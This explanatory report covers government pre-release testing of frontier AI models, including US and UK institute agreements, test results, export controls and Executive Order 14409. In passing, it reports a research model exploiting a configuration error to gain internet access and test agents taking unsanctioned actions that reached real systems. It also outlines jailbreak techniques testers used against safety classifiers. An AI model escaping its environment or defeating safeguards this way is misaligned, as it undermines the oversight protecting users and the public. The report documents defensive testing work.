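# Pre-release government review of frontier AI models and commitments to coordinate launches with national authorities

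## What government review before release means

On June 30, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed an export license for its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity.

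Lutnick's letter came out of a wider practice called pre-release review, in which a government body tests or examines an AI model before the developer releases it widely. The practice applies to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Britain began building a testing team in November 2023, and the first American agreements with developers date from 2024. Most of the practice rests on voluntary commitments, which no statute obliges developers to make.

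Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out the case for such testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). It argued that state testers can check a company's claims about its own model because they have no commercial interest in the result, and that they can draw on secret knowledge of threats that the company lacks. But it also warned that the science was too immature for a test to certify a system as safe. A review therefore gives a developer findings about particular risks, but no government assurance about the model as a whole.

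### The stages of a launch

A launch usually has four stages. The developer finishes training the model, its employees start using it, a small group of outside organizations gets access, and then the general public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the same process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before employees use it more widely, the company checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitoring can catch unsafe actions, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and outside parties test the most capable models.

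Some risks arise well before anyone outside the company uses the model. Once OpenAI's employees have a model, they can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Problems can also arise during research. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A government review timed to the public launch would come too late to prevent that kind of problem.

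The outside organizations in the third stage are the trusted partners, who receive a model before, or instead of, the general public. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training, filters and user monitoring. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. One trained model can therefore be at two stages of launch on the same day, so a reviewer has to know which safeguards apply to which users.

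A government review can happen at any point along this path. Anthropic has given American and British testers prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, a stage that precedes the public launch. Reviews also continue after release. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

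Testing a model early gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, but the developer may keep changing the model afterwards. Testing just before launch covers the version the public will get but leaves little time to act on the results. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one, though it conceded that nobody yet knew how to define "similar enough". It also saw reasons to test again after launch, for instance when a developer connects a model to new tools or when outside researchers discover a new way around its safeguards.

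### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. To test hacking skills, UK AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a flag in a target computer system and the model, equipped with software tools, has to find it. Other tests have the model answer long lists of technical questions, or compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with an ordinary internet search.

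A safeguard test measures how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat. The tester looks for a jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Often the tester must get past a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviors.

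Testing a model's capabilities requires different access from testing its safeguards. If a model refuses a tester's request to write code that breaks into a server, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the code. For capability tests, UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In the United States, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

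Testers need a model's safeguards switched on, in the form that users will encounter. Ordinary access to the finished product is useful because some faults lie in how its parts work together. UK AISI's end-to-end tests of OpenAI's products in 2025 found configuration errors that let malicious content through without triggering the moderation system. But testers with only ordinary access spend much of their time guessing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company also gave testers versions of its models at every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for each request. The scores show testers whether a change to an attack has brought it closer to evading the classifiers.

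Such generous access makes the results harder to interpret, because a jailbreak found this way can overstate the danger from the public. While UK AISI worked, OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, advantages that real attackers don't have. By the end of the collaboration, beating the full system took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

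Capability tests tend to err in the opposite direction. Testers can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that they asked in the wrong way or did not let the model work long enough. In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that standard tests cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A government tester with a small computing budget may therefore underrate a model that a well-funded attacker could push further. Anthropic's June 2026 promises include a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.

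Time is the other scarce resource. In its 2024 pilot scheme UK AISI sorted its tests into tiers, each of which could trigger the next:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored attempts to draw out capabilities, new attack strategies, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

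Testing a model that raised concern at each tier would probably take more than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, if the testers worked through the tiers in sequence. UK AISI saves time by designing its tests and outlining its report before it receives the model.

Testers want the developer to promise not to log their prompts, since a company that knew the questions could prepare for them. The developer wants its unreleased model kept secret, and UK AISI uses code names for companies and individual tests. A model with reduced safeguards is a hazard even in a government laboratory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July 2026, by agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these actions reached real systems, though UK AISI identified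 no resulting harm.

### The government bodies

Five bodies recur in the cases:

- CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its name until June 2025 was the US AI Safety Institute.
- UK AISI, which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.
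- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs US export controls.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US electronic intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity, and the NSA director must consult its head before making that decision.

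The Commerce Department thus includes both the main American testers and the officials who can restrict a model's export. The law does not require those officials to wait for the testers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that other agencies had not reviewed the export controls on Anthropic's models and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Four degrees of government power

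In the weakest form of review, the government only gives advice. Its testers report what they found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to launch. UK AISI works this way. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes the aims as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out a law.

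An agreed delay goes further, because the developer consents to hold a model back when the government asks. OpenAI, for example, postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

A condition on release allows a launch only on terms the government sets. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the controls took effect, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on a list attached to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained subject to the controls.

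The strongest degree is a legal prohibition. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company alone, without a general rule. A license requirement forbids exporting a named item without government permission. It can extend to "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic came under such a requirement on June 12, 2026, and shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis and said the step appeared to be a significant new use of export powers.

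In practice, these degrees of review overlap. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models authorizes no mandatory licensing of new models. But its general provisions preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer asked to delay a release now knows what the government can do if the developer declines. The law did not require OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but OpenAI agreed to do so after its closest rival had lost the use of two models overnight that same season.

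### Questions for each case

Arrangements that look alike from outside can differ a good deal in their terms, and six questions bring out the differences.

A civilian institute, an intelligence agency or several bodies together may test the model. For example, experts from across the US government may join CAISI's evaluations, and CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings.

UK AISI has selected models for testing that seemed likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Under Executive Order 14409, selection depends on a measured threshold for cyber capabilities, but the measuring process is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models should qualify.

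A fixed review period gives the developer a date to plan around, but an open-ended collaboration is better suited to work on safeguards. For example, UK AISI and OpenAI went through repeated rounds of attack and repair from May to August 2025, meeting roughly every week.

UK AISI has published assessments of several named models. CAISI's count of evaluations includes some on advanced models that remain unreleased, so the public may never learn that a given test took place.

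After a bad result, the developer may fix the fault and launch on schedule, the developer and the government may agree to delay the launch, or the government may intervene. Few arrangements specify in advance which of these will happen. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that its long-term ambition was to define beforehand which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

A developer can in principle withdraw from voluntary testing, but the government may have more leverage. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or if circumstances change.

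## The testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

Voluntary testing began with commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made to the Biden White House on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to test their models before release for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They also promised to have independent experts do some of the testing, but did not promise to let governments test the models.

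Governments gained a role in November 2023, when a group of governments and leading developers agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, that states should help test new frontier models before and after release, above all for national security risks. This pledge, too, was not legally binding. Britain already had a testing team, the United States was setting up its own institute, and the two governments agreed to cooperate in April 2024. UK AISI was the first of the two institutes to test an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic gave it the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching the model in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the US institute.

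On August 29, 2024, the US institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute had no power to block a launch.

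### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes first tested a model together that autumn, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering and was released on December 5. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards.

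Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They asked the models questions, had scientists probe them by hand, and gave them tasks to carry out as agents. In an agent task, the testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model reasons in writing and proposes an action, such as running a command. The software carries out the action in an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

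US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tried to keep a poor set-up from lowering Claude's scores. Staff first ran preliminary versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for problems that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and virtual environments, ran the full set, and found a few more bugs when they reviewed the results. For o1, experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American testers with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

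The testers also ran older models through the same tasks. If a new model does no better than models the public has had for months, its release probably adds little danger. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1 they used those same three models and the upgraded Claude. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

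| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

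Most of these differences are small, and NIST warned that the smaller ones might fall within the margin of error. The institutes calculated that margin by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For o1's 45% on 40 challenges, if each counts as solved or unsolved, the result is √(0.45 × 0.55) / √40, or about 8 percentage points, so o1's ten-point lead is only a little more than one standard error. O1 also solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could, which is better evidence than the percentage.

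Scores from the two reports are also hard to compare. All four comparison models in the o1 test were also in the Claude test, where none of them solved more than 36% of the apprentice-level challenges. In the o1 test, the best of them solved 46%. On the American test of improving other AI models, the upgraded Claude scored 57% in the first report, but no comparison model scored above 49% in the second. The testers probably changed their set-up between the two, and such a change moved the scores about as much as a new model did.

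Only the US institute published results in biology. It gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and the model scored well below human experts in most categories. With bioinformatics software, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as the comparison models and also improved with tools. Testing without the software would have underestimated how much either model could help a user with ordinary laboratory programs.

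The safeguard results for Claude were worse. Publicly available jailbreaks tried by the American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards as well. NIST wrote that both results matched earlier research on other AI systems, and that developers may have protections against misuse beyond those the institutes tested. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch, and the results became public four weeks after it.

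The testers described their time with each model only as a "limited period" and wrote that a longer test with more resources could reach firmer conclusions. They also wrote that users would probably find better ways to draw out Claude's abilities and bypass its safeguards. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which may have lowered the scores. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They built workarounds, but NIST acknowledged that a better-optimized version might score higher on many tests. That may explain part of o1's poor results in software engineering. The Claude report also carries a disclaimer that its results do not indicate whether the model "is safe or appropriate for release".

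### Why the agreements outlived the reporting duty

While these tests went on, the largest developers were also legally required to report to the government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for the national defense. Companies training or planning to train the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of their own safety tests. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

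This duty applied to every company above the threshold. Companies had to report the results of their own tests, but they did not have to let officials test their models. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

The testing agreements continued after the change of president. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American institute for more than a year, a period that began under the previous president. One legal reason is that the agreements were memoranda between the institute and each company, which could remain in effect without the 2023 order. The reporting duty existed only because of a presidential order, so the next president could revoke it. The institute itself was created after the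 2023 order, but it was part of NIST, a much older agency that Congress had created. Ending the testing would have required a separate decision by the government or a company.

Neither side had much reason to make that decision. People with national security expertise were attacking the companies' products to find weaknesses, for free. The new administration disliked regulation, but these agreements didn't regulate anyone, and they showed officials what the leading models could do. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the work as a task from Trump himself, who wanted the center to help protect American companies from AI security risks. The Biden administration had presented the same agreements as a contribution to safe and trustworthy AI.

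The government lost coverage after January 2025. The order would have required any developer that crossed the threshold to report. Without it, the government depended on developers that had chosen to sign agreements, and until May 2026 NIST had announced agreements with only two.

### What the testers found in 2025

In 2025 the institutes' published work shifted from measuring capabilities to attacking safeguards and products. In July CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user, and found two flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

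CAISI's testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they combined these familiar kinds of software flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the weaknesses.

UK AISI's rounds of attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules. It also retrained some classifiers and tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found. OpenAI didn't say how long these repairs took, so its one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent may not be typical.

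Anthropic had both institutes attack its safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. The testers tested several versions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after launch. Some attacks misled the classifiers with false information planted in the text. Others disguised a harmful request or broke it into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

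The repairs varied in size. Anthropic patched the weaknesses that let planted information through. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch would not have solved, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. In September 2025, Anthropic was still using the jailbreak from the automated system to improve its defenses. It did not say how long any of the repairs took.

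Nearly all of this detail comes from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day. CAISI's statement, published two weeks later, was a few paragraphs long, and both CAISI and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts. A company has little reason to describe a flaw it could not fix or a warning it ignored. Still, the accounts include unflattering details, such as a 50% success rate against OpenAI's own product and a safeguard design that Anthropic had to rebuild.

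### Whether time and access were enough

Critics have complained about limited access since the tests began. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about the original model, contrasted the access Anthropic gave outside testers with practice at Google's DeepMind, which let external groups turn safety filters down or off. Critics argue that testers who get a few weeks with a restricted or unfinished model will miss the dangers that matter, and that the company can still advertise that a government tested its product.

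The 2024 tests support much of this with regard to capabilities. For example, o1's low scores came from a version with known faults, so they are weak evidence that a better-optimized version would be harmless.

Time pressure limits tests of safeguards less, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. In late 2024, testers got past Claude's built-in protections in a limited period, and the American testers did so using only publicly available jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products in response to the flaws found in 2025. Short, voluntary tests can therefore produce valuable findings, and the objection holds only in the sense that nobody can infer safety from a test in which the testers found nothing.

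The better results of 2025 also came after the companies had removed many of the old limits. UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's safeguards, and Anthropic worked with the institutes for about a year, with daily contact in critical phases. Both companies supplied models without safeguards and shared internal information. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can yield more than one-off tests before a launch, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. Their experience suggests that the early critics were right to ask for more access and that a deadline tied to the launch date suits this work poorly.

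Even with more access, testers who found a serious problem just before a launch had no power under the agreements to make the company fix it. Both companies made the repairs they described voluntarily, and neither mentioned postponing a release because of the institutes' findings.

### New names, new signatories and fewer reports

The American institute changed its emphasis along with its name in June 2025. In an opinion piece published the day after Lutnick announced the new name, Carvao (2025) saw a move from safety toward "secure innovation". SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, noted at the time that the voluntary agreements remained among the renamed center's tasks.

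On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy program. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST said the purposes of the agreements included sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of the international competition in AI. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback on the tests. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms or what controls it might impose after a bad result.

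As the center's access grew, it published less. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 30 letter, arguing that open findings help other researchers, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He pointed to the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

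Despite the pause, the center released an assessment on July 17 of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release in June. The assessment put its overall capabilities level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking skills level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The center could test GLM-5.2 without an agreement because Z.ai had already published the model. The center has published far less about its tests of unreleased American models, which depend on the developers' consent and often concern their trade secrets.

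By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified testing among its duties. In November the latest news on that page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment. In late October, however, the center's partner Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.

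The center has also lost two directors and some of its independence from the White House. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

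Some critics fear that political staff could now soften or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. That would undercut the main argument for government testers, which is that they have no stake in the result. Because the center publishes little, outsiders cannot check whether the fear is justified. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

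## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House was drafting the order in May, while the Commerce Department was adding developers to its own, narrower testing agreements. The order brings intelligence and financial officials into work that had belonged mainly to CAISI and sets up a classified test of hacking ability. It also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other outsiders get them. The working rules are in a separate voluntary framework, which officials completed by August 1 and showed only to selected companies.

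### How Mythos changed the administration's mind

The Trump administration began by removing government checks on AI. Weeks after Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The company said that the model could, when a user directed it to, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but shared it with selected organizations, as Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that 150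 organizations received it.

The news prompted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to call an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and its own preview program, Daybreak, so Anthropic's restraint could no longer keep such abilities scarce. The two companies were also deciding which banks, utilities and government agencies could fix their systems first, and federal agencies were scrambling for access to Mythos alongside other organizations.

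In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted it, and the May draft of the order made vetting voluntary.

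### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

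David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still had influence from outside the White House, had spoken to the president shortly before. He argued that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that Trump was also unhappy because some chief executives could not attend. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

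Industry's main complaint was the length of the review. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and New Kerala (2026), citing CNN, mentions a push for around 14 days. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it couldn't put off a decision forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. After a meeting on June 1, which Sacks joined remotely, Trump approved a version with a 30-day window.

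The leaked draft and the signed order are otherwise almost the same, as Pompilio noted on the day of signing in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). Both contain the same clause against mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for such language. If so, they had succeeded before the cancelled ceremony, and the 12-day delay changed little besides the length of the window.

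Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). That is true only if a developer can finish its other launch preparations while the government tests the model. A company that submits a model already ready for launch would still have to wait, though for one month instead of three.

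A 90-day window would have had drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a participating company would launch later than one that stayed out. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review every model, since developers had recently released six within three months. But 30 days is short for tests as demanding as UK AISI's longest ones, and the new order adds agencies that may also want time to review each model.

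### How the procedure works

The procedure starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tests for scoring models. The order, which the White House published in full, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They must consult the White House and NIST. The NSA's director then sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

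The wording leaves some doubt about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean only choosing the threshold or also deciding whether each model meets it. Outside analysts have generally assumed that the director does both.

A developer can ask the government during development whether its model is covered. Officials may share their assessments "as appropriate", but the order does not oblige them to. It also sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

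If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and keep the model secure. Accounts differ on when those days end. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) describe a review before public release. The order counts the days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as does the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress.

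The White House may have caused some of the confusion. According to the article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a White House fact sheet gave the government and the trusted partners up to 30 days of early access before public release. A fact sheet cannot change the text of an order, but the companies would follow the unpublished framework, which could have settled on either date.

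The difference matters when a developer launches in stages. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on March 31, 2027, and to the public on April 28:

| Rule | Earliest government access | Days before partners | Days before the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | March 1, 2027 | 30 | 58 |
| 30 days before public release | March 29, 2027 | 2 | 30 |
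| May draft | December 31, 2026 | 90 | 118 |

To hand the model over on March 1, the company must already know that it is covered, so it would have to ask in, say, early February, when the model might still be changing. In March the government tests the model and agrees with the company on a list of partners. From March 31 the banks and power companies have four weeks to find and repair flaws in their own systems before the public gets the same tool. If the rule counted back from public release instead, the government would get the model only two days before the partners did and could hardly influence who received it or with what safeguards.

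Now suppose that on March 20 the testers find that the model can break into software many banks use. The order does not specify what should happen next. The company could strengthen its safeguards, warn the software's maker, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned.

The two readings give the same result for Anthropic's June 9, 2026 launch, because Mythos 5 went to partners and Fable 5 to the public on the same day. A 30-day window would have opened on May 10, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

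The order calls on developers to "collaborate" with the government in choosing trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. It sets no criteria for the choice and does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. Another provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Those organizations might otherwise be the last to get access, since a developer choosing alone has more reason to favor large customers.

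### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order gave Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the response when a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The clearinghouse coordinates software scanning so that teams do not get in each other's way. It also looks for vulnerabilities itself and checks whether reported ones are real, which matters because AI tools can produce long lists of suspected flaws. It then decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates the repairs and the distribution of software patches.

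The order does not connect this work to the 30-day review. If government testers use an unreleased model to discover a flaw in a widely used program, the order does not require them to report the flaw to the clearinghouse. This gap is especially significant for the NSA, because an intelligence agency can use an unrepaired flaw to spy on others.

Treasury was also a surprising choice to lead. CSIS pointed out that most of the government's cybersecurity expertise is in other departments, which have only consulting roles. It attributed the choice to concern for the financial sector and to Bessent's activity since Mythos. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a central store of sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers.

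### What "voluntary" means

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A developer therefore breaks no rule, and faces no penalty under the order, if it never asks about its model's status, refuses access, or launches on the first day of the window.

The clause limits only the powers officials may derive from that section, so it did not prevent the export controls on Anthropic. Congress could also make testing mandatory, and a president could replace the order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

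Developers also have practical reasons to cooperate. TechTarget questioned whether participation would really be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the administration was running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

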